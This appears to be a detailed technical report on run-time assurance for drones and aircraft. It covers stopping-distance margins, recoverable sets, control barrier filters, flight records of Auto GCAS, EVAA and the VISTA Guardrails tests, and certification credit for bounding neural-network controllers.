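Default values can be wrong for a particular aircraft. In *Operational Permit*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) describe their application to fly a tilt-wing drone across the German state of Saxony. The authority's formulas assumed a maximum roll of 30 degrees, a climb angle of 45 degrees and a thrust of twice the weight. The drone could roll to 40 degrees, climbed best at 32 degrees and had a thrust of about 1.5 times its weight. Its steeper roll shortens a stop, but its weaker thrust lengthens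 it. If the drone leaves through the top of its area, the climb angle affects how much height it needs to level off. At the cruising speed of 25 m/s, the adjusted formula gives about 10 metres, compared with 19 metres at the default angle. Baader and colleagues consider it mandatory to change the formulas when the aircraft needs more room than the formulas allow. When it needs less, changing them gives the operator a larger area to fly in.

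A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so it has to turn away. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority notes that the contingency volume may depend partly on the turn radius. At 20 m/s and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is v²/(g × tan 30°), or about 71 metres. The half-second delay adds 10 metres, and the time needed to roll into the turn adds more.

### The states from which recovery still works

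Each of these calculations finds the combinations of position and speed from which the recovery function can still keep the aircraft within its bounds. These combinations form the recoverable set. For the braking drone, with delay ignored, the set contains every state in which the distance to the fence is at least v²/(2a). ASTM's coverage formula requires such a set for each recovery function, and the trigger threshold has to lie far enough inside the set's edge to cover the delay.

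Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the recoverable states from the larger set of allowed states. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, so its state is allowed, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. A monitor that checks only whether the aircraft is still inside its bounds will miss such states until it is too late.

The recoverable set depends on the recovery function. *On the Design and Optimization of an Autonomous Microgravity Enabling Aerial Robot* (2016) defines it for one of the simplest, cutting power to the motors. The drone's "critical volume" is the largest part of the geofenced space from which it would still fall inside the fence. Without air resistance, a drone flying level at 10 m/s would travel 32 metres horizontally when falling from 50 metres, but only 10 metres when falling from 5. It must therefore keep further from the fence when it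 flies higher. A recovery function that could brake would allow a larger volume, but the designer would have to assure more software.

### Computing the set in advance

Engineers can find the recoverable set before flight using reachability analysis, which determines which states can lead to which others. In a common version, they divide the possible states into a grid and mark every state beyond the fence as a failure. They then mark each state from which the recovery function would take the aircraft into a marked state in the next time step, assuming the worst permitted gust. They repeat this step until there are no more states to mark. The unmarked states form the recoverable set, and in flight the monitor only has to look up whether the current state is in it.

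The lookup is fast, but computing the values beforehand can be impossible. With 100 values for each variable, a grid for distance and speed has 10,000 points. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified aircraft model with eight variables, which would need 10¹⁶ points, and a quadrotor model with 13, which would need 10²⁶.

Engineers can avoid the grid by finding a formula for a smaller region that is certainly safe, but this region leaves out some states that are also safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight on a damped spring, whose position and speed must each stay between −1 and 1. A standard proof method yields a safe ellipse that covers about 69% of the allowed square. They point out that the ellipse is not the largest safe region, so a monitor that used it would sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

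A set computed in advance can also become wrong if its assumptions no longer hold, for example because of a heavier payload, a damaged motor or a new no-fly zone. The drone cannot repeat a long computation in flight to correct it.

### Simulating the recovery in flight

The alternative is to test only the state that the aircraft is about to enter. Many times a second, the monitor uses the complex function's latest command to predict the aircraft's state one step ahead, then simulates the recovery manoeuvre from that state. If the simulated aircraft stays within its bounds and finishes in a condition known to be safe, the monitor allows the command. If not, the recovery function takes over. The monitor confirmed one step earlier that the aircraft could recover safely from its current state.

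The simulation must continue until the aircraft reaches a safe final condition. If the same drone is flying at 20 m/s, 45 metres from the fence, and the brakes act at once, it travels 42 metres in the first 3 seconds. A simulation that stopped there would wrongly classify the state as safe, because the drone is still moving at 8 m/s and needs another 8 metres to stop, which would take it 5 metres past the fence. The safe final condition is hovering or, for a winged aircraft, flying a safe holding circle. Singletary and colleagues use a 180-degree turn at constant height.

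Simulating one manoeuvre takes much less computing than mapping every state, and engineers can add a new obstacle by changing the simulation's inputs. However, the computer must finish the simulation on time in every cycle, and small errors in the model or the wind estimate grow as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. The simulation also checks only some points along the path. At 20 m/s, points a tenth of a second apart are 2 metres apart, so the aircraft could clip a corner of a no-fly zone between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues suggest spacing the points more closely or tightening the bounds slightly.

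Designers can combine the two methods. They compute a modest safe region in advance, and in flight the monitor simulates only until the simulated aircraft enters it. A larger region allows a shorter and more accurate simulation.

Simulation also makes it possible to use an unverified backup planner. The planner proposes an escape path, and the aircraft stores it only if a trusted check finds it safe. If the planner later fails to find a new path, the aircraft follows the last stored path. Hobbs and colleagues say this design can still carry a formal guarantee. But F3269 requires a recovery function to be assured, so the designer would have to assure at least the checking, storing and following of the path, and treat the planner as untrusted.

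### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

So far the complex function has had either full control or none. A control barrier function gives it partial control by limiting the commands more tightly as the aircraft approaches the edge of its recoverable set.

For the drone at the fence, let d be the distance to the fence and, ignoring delay, define

h = d − v²/(2a)

This is the distance that would be left over if the drone braked fully now. It has to stay at zero or above. Let u be the acceleration towards the fence, with negative values for braking. The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and the speed v changes at the rate u, so h changes at the rate

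−v − vu/a

The barrier rule allows h to shrink, but no faster than γh, where γ is a constant that the designer chooses. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. Written out, the rule is

−v − vu/a ≥ −γh

and solving for u, for a drone moving towards the fence, gives

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

With γ = 0.5 per second, braking of 4 m/s² and a speed of 20 m/s, the limits are:

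| Distance to fence | Spare distance h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 130 m | 80 m | 4 m/s² |
| 100 m | 50 m | 1 m/s² |
| 90 m | 40 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 60 m | 10 m | −3 m/s² (brake) |
| 50 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² (brake fully) |

If the neural network commands 2 m/s² at 100 metres, the filter reduces this to 1 m/s². If it commands gentle braking that already satisfies the limit, the filter changes nothing. The limit never requires more than full braking while h is zero or above, so the drone can always meet it. The rule can limit the acceleration because h includes the speed. If h were only the distance d, its rate of change would be −v, and the acceleration would not appear in the rule.

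The value of γ determines how early the filter acts. With γ = 0.25, the drone at 100 metres must already brake at 1.5 m/s². With γ = 2, it may hold its speed until 60 metres but must then brake much harder. A low value gives a gentler slowdown but takes up more of the flying area.

The calculation must account for delay separately. A command calculated at 60 metres takes effect half a second later, when a drone at constant speed is only 50 metres from the fence. At 60 metres, the filter must therefore command full braking instead of 3 m/s². This point of intervention agrees with the original stopping distance.

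An aircraft that can roll, climb and change speed has several commands to limit at once. The usual filter solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle to find the permitted command closest to the one requested. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the problem may have no solution if a disturbance has pushed the aircraft out of its safe set, so the aircraft still needs a backup controller. They also compared switching with filtering in simulations of an object accelerating towards a boundary. The filters kept slightly further from the boundary than the switches. Each method behaved much the same whether the safe set came from a formula or from simulated recoveries.

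Singletary and colleagues avoid the optimisation by mixing the requested command with the backup command. If λ is the backup's share, the output is (1 − λ) times the requested command plus λ times the backup command. The share is close to zero deep inside the safe set and reaches one at its edge. When λ is 0.5, a request for 2 m/s² and a backup command of −4 m/s² give an output of −1 m/s². They have used this method on a quadrotor, which slowed from more than 100 kilometres per hour and stopped before a virtual fence, and later on an F-16.

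### Does a filter have one source?

A filtered command depends on both the complex function and the safety calculation, whereas the switch in F3269 may pass on only the source that the monitor has selected. Hobbs and colleagues write that the second edition of the standard "opens the door" to filtering designs, but they do not explain how such designs would meet this rule.

The most plausible way is to treat the whole filter as a recovery function. The filter takes the complex function's command as one of its inputs, and the monitor selects the filter when the aircraft is near the fence. The switch then has a single source, the filter, even though the complex function influences the filter's output. Mixing the two commands in the switch itself would break the rule that the switch's output must come from one function.

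A second problem with this reading is that a recovery function may use only assured data, and ASTM sends the complex function's output through the input manager only for the monitor's use. The input manager can confirm that a command is a valid number in the expected range, but not that it is a good command. A correctly built filter's output is safe for any command in that range, so the arrangement seems to fit the rule's purpose, but the authority has to decide whether it fits the wording.

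A filter that runs all the time would fit less well, because the monitor must be able to switch from the complex function to a recovery function and back, and a permanent filter gives it nothing to switch between. In the example, the designer could have the monitor select the filter at 130 metres. If the drone cannot accelerate at more than 4 m/s², the filter's limit has no effect at that point, so the handover causes no jolt.

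The filter must also meet the assurance level for the job. This is manageable for the one-line limit above, but an optimisation program that must find an answer before every deadline is much harder to assure than a switch and a simple braking routine. The designer would also still need a conventional recovery function for when the program finds no answer.

### Too late or too early

A larger margin makes the drone less likely to cross the fence, but causes more unnecessary interventions. If errors in the stopping distance follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 metres, a drone with a 10-metre margin would cross the fence in about one recovery in 44. A 15-metre margin reduces this to one in 740, and 20 metres to one in 32,000. The real risk at 20 metres is probably higher, because strong gusts and large positioning errors happen more often than a bell curve predicts.

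The threshold reduces the usable flying area. On a square site 400 metres wide with an 84-metre threshold on every side, the drone can fly at 20 m/s in any direction over 34% of the site. At 10 m/s, with the same allowances for error and wind, the threshold is 29 metres and the usable share is 73%. A designer who needs more usable area may do better to reduce the speed near the fence than to trim the margins.

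ASTM gives no figure for false alarms, but a designer can set a limit by experiment, as the designers of the F-16's ground collision avoidance system did. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, engineers decided that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

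For the drone at 20 m/s, 1.5 seconds is 30 metres, so interventions between 60 and 90 metres from the fence would meet the same criterion, and the 84-metre threshold just passes. But the 1.5-second figure reflects the comfort of fighter pilots. With nobody on board, an operator would care more about how many missions are lost. Hobbs and colleagues add that the right balance between false alarms and missed interventions depends on the use. Designers of lift doors, for example, should accept many false alarms, because a door that reopens for no reason is a small annoyance, while one that closes on a person is dangerous.

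False alarms can easily outnumber real ones, because real ones are rare. If a drone approaches the fence 10,000 times and the complex function misbehaves once, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate will intervene unnecessarily about 100 times. Waiting for three readings in a row would filter out many isolated sensor errors, but a drone flying at 20 m/s would travel another 4 metres during the two extra readings at ten readings a second, or 40 metres at one reading a second.

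### Switching back and forth

The threshold can cause repeated switching. The 60-metre figure allows for a half-second delay, but the system may usually react faster. If braking starts after a tenth of a second, the drone is still 58 metres away. One second later it is 40 metres away and has slowed to 16 m/s. At that speed it needs exactly 40 metres to stop, including the half-second allowance, so a monitor that applied the rule literally would return control to the neural network. If the network accelerated again, the monitor would take over almost at once, and the cycle would repeat all the way to the fence.

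Each of these interventions may be safe, but the abrupt changes wear out motors and can interrupt other equipment on board. A designer can reduce them by setting a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it. For example, the monitor could intervene with 60 metres left and return control only when the drone is at least 20 metres further away than its speed requires. Another option is to latch the recovery, as the F-16 system does, so that it continues until the aircraft meets a specific condition, such as completing a turn, or until a person resets it. A latched recovery wastes more of the flight after a false alarm, so a designer who uses one has more reason to keep false alarms rare.

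Filtering avoids sudden switches between the pilot and the backup, but the aircraft can still oscillate. When the F-16's pilot kept pushing against a height limit, the aircraft bounced gently as the pilot's share of control rose and fell. Singletary and colleagues could have damped this by giving the backup more authority, but they chose to leave the pilot more control.

### When the model is wrong

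All of these methods predict what the aircraft will do, and the guarantee fails if the prediction is too optimistic. Suppose the designer assumes braking of 4 m/s² and sets the threshold at 60 metres, but the drone achieves only 3 m/s². After the delay it has 50 metres left, and it crosses the fence at 10 m/s, half its original speed. The F-16 filter had a milder version of this problem because its simplified model of the controls let the aircraft exceed its g-force limits by fractions of a g.

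Engineers can allow for such errors by requiring safety for every disturbance within a stated range. If wind may push the drone towards the fence with up to 1 m/s², the drone can rely on only 3 m/s² of its 4 m/s² braking. At 20 m/s and 100 metres from the fence, the spare distance falls from 50 to 33 metres. The filter must then command braking of 1.5 m/s² at a point where the original version allowed acceleration of 1 m/s².

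A monitor that simulates recoveries can allow for wind by predicting a range of possible paths and intervening if any of them leaves the bounds. Engineers can't simulate every gust, but for many aircraft models they can calculate a box that contains all the possible states. Hobbs and colleagues describe a method that does this with one simulation of a model twice the size of the original. The box usually grows with time and includes states the aircraft could never reach, so a long recovery may lead to very early interventions. The guarantee still holds only within the stated range, so it doesn't apply if the designer allows for 1 m/s² of acceleration from wind and a gust produces 2 m/s².

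Measuring the aircraft's braking ability in flight would reduce the need for worst-case assumptions. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex* gives an example in which the measured ability is three times the worst-case figure. If delay is ignored, the safe speed at a given distance is then about 1.7 times as high. However, conditions can change during the approach. If the estimate drops from 4 to 3 m/s² when the drone is 65 metres from the fence at 20 m/s, the required distance jumps from 60 to 77 metres, and the drone is too close to stop in time. The paper's air taxi becomes temporarily unsafe in the same way while it slows to its new safe speed. A designer who uses live estimates therefore needs a margin for how quickly those estimates can fall.

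No margin covers every error, so the designer also has to plan for a recovery that falls short. The drone design in *DesCert* (2022) covers the case where wind carries a drone over its fence, or closer to it than the margin for navigation error permits. The drone has five seconds to return to a target position a set margin inside the fence. If it gets there in time, it continues its mission. Otherwise, it lands and reports its location to the ground station.

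## How well has bounding worked in flight?

The largest flight record for run-time assurance comes from US Air Force F-16s, which carry an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). The bounded function is the pilot. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a training flight in which a student passed out during a turn at more than eight times the pull of gravity (8 g). The jet fell from above three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds while the instructor radioed the student to recover. With less than four seconds left before impact, the jet rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and levelled off. The instructor could not tell at first whether the student or the system had flown the recovery, but the recording from the cockpit's head-up display later showed that it was the system.

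### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The monitor predicts the jet's path from its altitude and satellite-derived position, and compares it with an onboard digital terrain map. If the path meets the terrain, the system prompts the pilot to evade. If the pilot does nothing, the system takes control at the last moment, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control once the jet is on a safe path. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the pilot can override the system.

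Shapiro lists three requirements for the system in order of priority. First, it must do no harm, meaning it must not put the jet out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, weapons delivery, combat manoeuvres or close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions. This order makes sense when the bounded function is a skilled pilot who is nearly always right and will stop using a system that interrupts for no reason, though it is strange for a safety system. For a geofence that protects people on the ground, a designer would probably swap the last two requirements.

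Development testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the tests resembled real emergencies, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about one in 560 recoveries. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the total at 141 flight hours and about 1,600 recoveries. That is about one recovery every five minutes, which means the test pilots were flying at the ground on purpose. The tests are therefore good evidence that the recovery works, but not of how often it would interrupt ordinary flying.

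The system had worked since the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because accident data did not seem to justify it. In 2003, Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed the data and found that they did not include flying hours, so nobody could calculate a crash rate. Once the hours were added, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too late or were incapacitated, rather than from combat or mechanical faults. The F-16s received the system in 2014.

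The latest official count comes from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), whose *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with AFRL and NASA, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither figure is dated, and a single recent save could explain the difference. According to Shapiro, the Air Force had forecast by 2016 that the system would save 10 lives and 14 or more aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. Both counts already exceed the forecast for lives.

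Counting an event as a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system, and in some cases the pilot helped with the recovery. Popular Science reported on two saves in 2020, in which the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and assisted with it. The Air Force Safety Center still credits the system with saving their lives, which seems fair because neither pilot was conscious when the recovery began.

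The tallies include successes but not needless recoveries, crashes that the system failed to prevent, or hours flown, a gap much like the one Mapes found in the accident data. AFRL states that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, the cause of 75% of F-16 deaths. The 98% figure describes what the system should be able to do, and a count of successes cannot confirm it.

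The F-16's good record also depends on how rarely its pilots need help. If 600 F-16s, roughly the number that carried the system by 2016, each flew 200 hours a year for ten years, they would fly 1.2 million hours. Twelve saves in that time would mean one emergency per 100,000 hours. Even if the recovery failed once in 560 attempts, the fleet would lose an aircraft that way only once in about 56 million hours. But if the same monitor and recovery protected an autopilot that headed for the ground once every ten hours, the recovery would fail once every 5,600 hours. So the F-16's record would not carry over to a learned function that often needed rescuing.

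The system also cannot detect some hazards. AFRL notes that the system relies on satellite positioning and a terrain database, so a wrong position or an outdated map could cause it to fail. A separate system, Auto ACAS, deals with other aircraft.

Military users have judged Auto GCAS's record good enough to install it on more aircraft. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026) reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. Air Force Reserve Command describes a 2001 crash of an F-16 without the system that killed the pilot and a photographer. A squadron commander believes an automatic recovery could have saved them.

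### NASA's several monitors

Auto GCAS guards against one danger with one manoeuvre. NASA engineers who had worked on it wanted to cover many dangers on many kinds of aircraft. According to Hook and Skoog, the engineers restructured the software between 2012 and 2017 to fit any vehicle type, and from 2015 they combined ground avoidance on small drones with a geofence and a forced landing system. The result was the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), whose "moral compass" gives control to the monitor that reports the gravest consequence.

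In some circumstances, EVAA may damage or destroy a drone to avoid an aircraft with people on board. NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* sets out how the team planned to build up to such decisions in four stages:

- Build one connects the sensors, and EVAA only reads their data.
- Build two lets a pilot or ground operator throw a switch that starts one of EVAA's avoidance manoeuvres.
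- Build three adds the monitors for terrain and other aircraft, which start manoeuvres by themselves.
- Build four adds the forced landing system, the geofence, route replanning and monitors for the aircraft's own health.

The second stage matters most for calculating stopping distance. The engineers triggered each manoeuvre on command so they could measure how much room it takes and use those measurements to decide when the later monitors must act. A designer who skips this step has to assume the aircraft's braking or turning performance.

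The test aircraft was to be the HQ-90, a drone of about 120 pounds that takes off vertically and then flies on wings. The pandemic stopped flying just as the team was ready for the second stage, so the engineers used a flight simulator at home. A person flew with a joystick, the simulator generated the sensor signals, and EVAA, running on the real flight hardware, took over when it detected a danger. This tested whether the software and hardware work together, but it could not test the sensors themselves or the effects of real gusts. A person also stood in for the untrusted function again.

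EVAA later flew on two Sikorsky helicopters, where NASA hosted it from 2022 as middleware, a layer between several automation programs and the rest of the aircraft. NASA's diagram of the planned combined exercise showed all the programs running at once, with the middleware passing on the output of only one, depending on the phase of flight. If the route planner could not resolve a conflict with another aircraft, the middleware would switch to a hazard-avoidance program. The ground avoidance monitor would then steer clear of simulated terrain. Rorie and Smith (2024) report in *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* that NASA completed the flights in October 2023 with crews aboard both helicopters.

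The helicopter work is useful evidence about arbitration, which Nagarajan and colleagues regard as an open research problem, but weaker evidence about bounding. The middleware chose between programs that each worked properly, which is easier than detecting one that is performing badly, and a crew was present to handle anything the middleware missed.

NASA's *Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture Project* describes a more ambitious aim for EVAA, a hierarchy in which predictable conventional systems have authority over machine-learning ones, so that the latter need a lower level of certification. The simulator sessions and helicopter flights tested parts of that hierarchy but did not show whether it can keep a machine-learning pilot within safe limits.

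### When the recovery ends the flight

Both Auto GCAS and EVAA try to keep the aircraft flying. If no one is on board, a designer can choose a much simpler recovery that sacrifices the aircraft to protect the people around it.

Safeguard, a device from NASA's Langley Research Center, takes this approach to geofencing. It is a separate unit that does not depend on the autopilot. It compares the drone's position and speed with stored boundaries, warns as the drone nears one, and can end the flight before the drone crosses it, for example by cutting power to the motors. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues, 2018) cites a separate, verified hardware device for geofencing as an alternative to its own approach, a software monitor with access to the drone's internal data.

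This separation goes further than F3269, which does not require separate hardware. It also makes the bounded function almost irrelevant, since the device needs no information about how the autopilot works. The drawback is a crude recovery, which must start early enough for the aircraft to hit the ground inside the fence. The device also does not protect people inside the approved area.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) applied the same idea to much larger aircraft in its Automated Low Altitude Air Delivery (ALAADy) study, which concerned unmanned cargo aircraft flying low over thinly populated land. If the aircraft is about to leave its permitted volume, the safety system ends the flight. The project's demonstrator was an unmanned gyrocopter. A gyrocopter suits this kind of recovery because the airflow keeps its rotor turning without engine power, so it descends steeply but does not plummet.

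Even when such a design works as intended, it leaves a damaged aircraft in a field, so its safety depends on the field being empty. ALAADy therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Auto GCAS does. The designer has less to assure on board, but has to show where the aircraft will come down and who might be there. The same recovery would be much harder to justify over a city, and the operator would lose an aircraft with each false alarm.

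### Monitors that only warn

German researchers have also studied how to build the monitor. They write the conditions for safe flight in a formal language, and software generates the monitor from them. This avoids mistakes a programmer could make when translating the conditions by hand. Before flight, engineers can also check the conditions for contradictions and calculate how much memory the monitor will need.

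Adolf and colleagues spent about a year using Lola, a language for writing monitoring conditions, on DLR's ARTIS research drones, the newest of which weighed up to 85 kilograms. They used the monitor to search flight logs, then ran it live on the flight computer on a test rig rather than in flight. The monitor shared hardware with the flight control, so a fixed limit on its memory use was important. They found the benefits for debugging immense, but writing the conditions was "extremely difficult and expensive". They also observed that failures in flight often come from unforeseen events that make the designers' assumptions false, not from coding errors. Even correct conventional software can therefore fail, which supports monitoring it as well as learned software.

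*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes applying the method in industry with a successor language, RTLola, during three years of work with Volocopter, a German maker of electric multirotor aircraft. Volocopter's safety target was one failure in a billion flight hours. A simple RTLola monitor takes three lines. The first names the altitude signal as an input, the next calculates its average over the last minute, updated every second, and the last sends a warning if the average exceeds 300.

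The monitors for the real aircraft had harder jobs:

- One checked a remote-control system that an outside company had developed. If the connection to the main controller failed, the system had 200 milliseconds to switch to the secondary one.
- Another calculated the distance to each side of the geofence and estimated the time until a crossing.
- A third compared the positions that other aircraft broadcast with readings from a second sensor, because an attacker can fake the broadcasts.
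- A fourth worked out the phase of flight, such as take-off, from several sensors that report at different times.

The last job shows why timing is difficult. Suppose one rotor's speed arrives ten times a second and the height only once a second. A monitor that compares the newest values may combine a new reading with one that is nearly a second old, and report that the drone is in no recognisable phase. Baumeister and colleagues instead had the monitor calculate the share of the last second for which each condition had held, and compare those shares. This averaging makes the monitor steadier but slower to respond. If such a monitor had to take control, the designer would need to add the distance flown during that delay to the stopping distance.

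Their main lesson concerns the development process. Engineers tested each monitor in up to four settings, first on recorded logs, then with a simulated aircraft, then on the real computers on the ground, and finally in flight. Each setting supplied data in a different form, and the aircraft's hardware and software changed often because Volocopter was a young company. Editing the monitor each time would have invalidated the earlier evidence that it was correct, so the engineers froze it after the log tests and put a replaceable adapter around it to translate the data.

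The adapter checks at the start that every signal the monitor needs is available. This catches a missing altitude signal, but might not catch an altitude given in feet when the monitor expects metres. Under F3269, the adapter would be part of the assured system and need its own evidence. Freezing the monitor reduces the work of repeated verification but does not remove it.

The team's test flight used the VoloDrone, a cargo aircraft that can carry 200 kilograms for 40 kilometres. Not every monitor reached the flight stage. The monitor on this flight ran in parallel with the aircraft and sent its findings to the remote pilot's ground station, but it could not take control. In F3269's terms, the VoloDrone had a safety monitor but no switch or automatic recovery function, so the remote pilot had to do both jobs. Baumeister and colleagues regard automatic responses as a next step. It is a large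 step because a false takeover can end the mission or destroy the aircraft, whereas a false warning distracts the pilot for a moment.

### A pilot attacks the limits

The most demanding published test of a bound that shares control took place at Edwards Air Force Base in California between 9 and 20 September 2024. Singletary and colleagues installed their control barrier function filter, Guardrails, on the VISTA, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses to test new control software. As far as they know, nobody had flown such a filter on a full-size winged aircraft before. A human pilot flew the jet, and as it approached a limit, Guardrails mixed the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn.

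Over five flights and 14 test points, the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits.

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Command stayed within the limit, but the measured load exceeded it by a fraction of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | No crossing, but a mild up-and-down motion near the limits |
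| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | The jet turned and flew alongside the fence |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Flew at the fence with the nose about five degrees down | The jet banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up |
| All three kinds | Attacked repeatedly, in one test for ten minutes | Fence and floor held, with slight load overshoots |

Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points. Under ASTM's definition, the run-time assurance system failed each time the load exceeded 4 g, however slightly, if 4 g was the predefined bound, but it passed if 4 g was an inner limit set below the true bound. Guardrails limited only the commanded load and did not calculate a safe region for the actual load. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the command or using a better model. In a certified system, the designer would have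 to choose one of these remedies before flight and state which limit was the true bound.

The pilot kept some control throughout the altitude test. Guardrails' share of control rose near the ceiling and floor but never reached 100%, and it fell quickly to zero when the pilot turned back towards the middle. At the geofence, its share was close to 100% while the pilot rolled hard towards the fence, so the jet barely responded. A pilot who keeps pushing in the wrong direction can therefore end up with almost no control.

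An aircraft has less room to maneuver when it must respect several limits at once. In one test, Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees to turn it along the fence. A level turn at that angle requires about 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit. At a slightly steeper bank, the jet would have had to exceed that limit or lose height, and it also had to stay above an altitude floor. The designers chose a backup turn that respected the fence, the load limit and the floor, but a tighter fence or a lower load limit could make such a turn impossible.

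The guardrails did not control airspeed, and in some tests the jet lost speed quickly. Singletary and colleagues propose limiting the nose's angle to the horizon and to the airflow to help prevent this. A fighter at 20,000 feet with a test pilot on board can recover from low speed, but a small winged drone near the ground might stall.

Guardrails also tended to intervene early, while the aircraft was still relatively far above the altitude floor. This mattered little for a test in open sky, but an aircraft that has to fly close to the ground to do its job would lose usable space.

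Fourteen successes are too few to establish a low failure rate. If the tests were independent and typical, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 19% per attack. The tests were also forgiving, because the floor and the fence were virtual and the pilot could disengage the system, as happened at the end of one test. They are valuable because they show that the system can resist a pilot who is trying to defeat it, whereas most flight tests show that a safety system does not intervene when nothing is wrong. But a person pushes against a limit in fairly predictable ways, and a faulty program might send commands that no pilot would think of.

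### Who or what was bounded

The cases differ most in the function that they bounded and in whether the monitor could act on its findings.

| Case | Bounded function | What the monitor could do | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Pilot | Take control | Air Force service since 2014 |
| Guardrails on the VISTA | Pilot | Share or take control | Five test flights |
| EVAA before the helicopter flights | Pilot with a joystick | Take control | Simulator |
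| EVAA on helicopters | Several automation programs, with a crew | Select one program's output | Test flights |
| Safeguard | Drone's autopilot | End the flight | Small drones |
| ALAADy | Cargo aircraft's automatic flight control | End the flight | Study with a demonstrator |
| ARTIS monitors | Conventional drone software | Report | Logs and a test rig |
| VoloDrone monitors | Conventional drone systems | Warn the remote pilot | Ground tests and a test flight |

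Three of the eight cases bounded a person, and the other five bounded mainly conventional automation. None clearly shows a monitor overruling a learned component in flight. The strongest evidence, from Auto GCAS and the VISTA, concerns people, who are usually competent and fail in ways engineers understand fairly well.

Some of this record still applies to learned components. A jet needs the same height to pull out of a dive whether a student or a neural network put it there, so the evidence about recoveries applies, as does the evidence about monitors that track only the aircraft's position and motion. But the record does not establish how often a learned function would need rescuing, or that the monitor's own information would be good. Every case above relied on conventional measurements such as satellite position, altitude or rotor speed, whose accuracy does not depend on whether the controller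 is learned. If the monitor had to rely on the output of a learned vision system, the quality of its information would depend on a learned component.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports that software described as an AI agent has also flown the VISTA, using a live infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of other aircraft in eight flights. The intercepts are evidence about the agent's flying, but they would tell us about a bound only if the agent had steered towards a limit and a monitor had stopped it.

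## How much certification credit does a bound earn?

An authority gives certification credit when it accepts less evidence about one part of an aircraft because another part protects against its failures. In run-time assurance, the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function together protect against failures of the complex function. The designer hopes that building these parts well will reduce the work needed on the complex function, perhaps to nothing.

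A design has to pass two separate checks. One uses development assurance levels, which describe how rigorously people developed each part, and the other uses failure probabilities, which describe how often the finished system may fail. Level C software has no known failure rate. A bound may earn more credit in one check than in the other.

### How a function and its guard share a level

The usual rules for dividing levels come from ARP4754A, which the engineering standards body SAE International published in 2010. Beland (2008) presented a mature draft of them at an FAA conference in *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels*. One problem the drafters wanted to fix was that engineers had often linked probabilities to levels improperly.

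The designer starts from a failure condition, such as the drone crashing into a crowd, and lists the parts that would have to go wrong together to cause it. A part that could cause it alone needs the full level. If several independent parts would all have to fail, the designer has two options.

| Failure condition | Level if one part can cause it | Option 1 | Option 2 | Lowest level for any other part |
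|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One part at A | Two parts at B | C |
| Hazardous | B | One part at B | Two parts at C | D |
| Major | C | One part at C | Two parts at D | No fixed minimum |

A bound fits option 1. If the failure would be catastrophic, the designer develops the guard to level A and the complex function to level C.

Bounding a neural network saves less certification work than it seems to. Level C keeps 62 of the 71 level A objectives in DO-178C, including the detailed requirements and code links that cannot be produced for a network. Level D has only 26 objectives and relies mainly on tests against the top-level requirements. Bounding a network therefore helps little if the failure would be catastrophic, but much more if it would be hazardous.

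The draft rules also limit the credit in other ways. Each part needs at least the level that its own failure would require if the other parts worked. If the network's mistakes only cut an inspection flight short, this rule adds little, but if they set off a parachute above a motorway, it may add a lot. The parts must also be independent in both requirements and design. Different teams might build the power-line drone's network and monitor and still both assume that five metres is a safe distance. Development and integration of the whole function must still meet level A, even if the network inside it is at level C.

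Beland notes that simple parts, such as relays, can count as level A if engineers have validated their requirements and fully tested or analysed the parts. A relay that acts as a guard by cutting power to the motors might qualify, but a program that plans an escape route would not.

### Does the complex function need a level of its own?

ASTM sets no minimum level for the complex function, so a design can comply with F3269 without any development evidence for that function.

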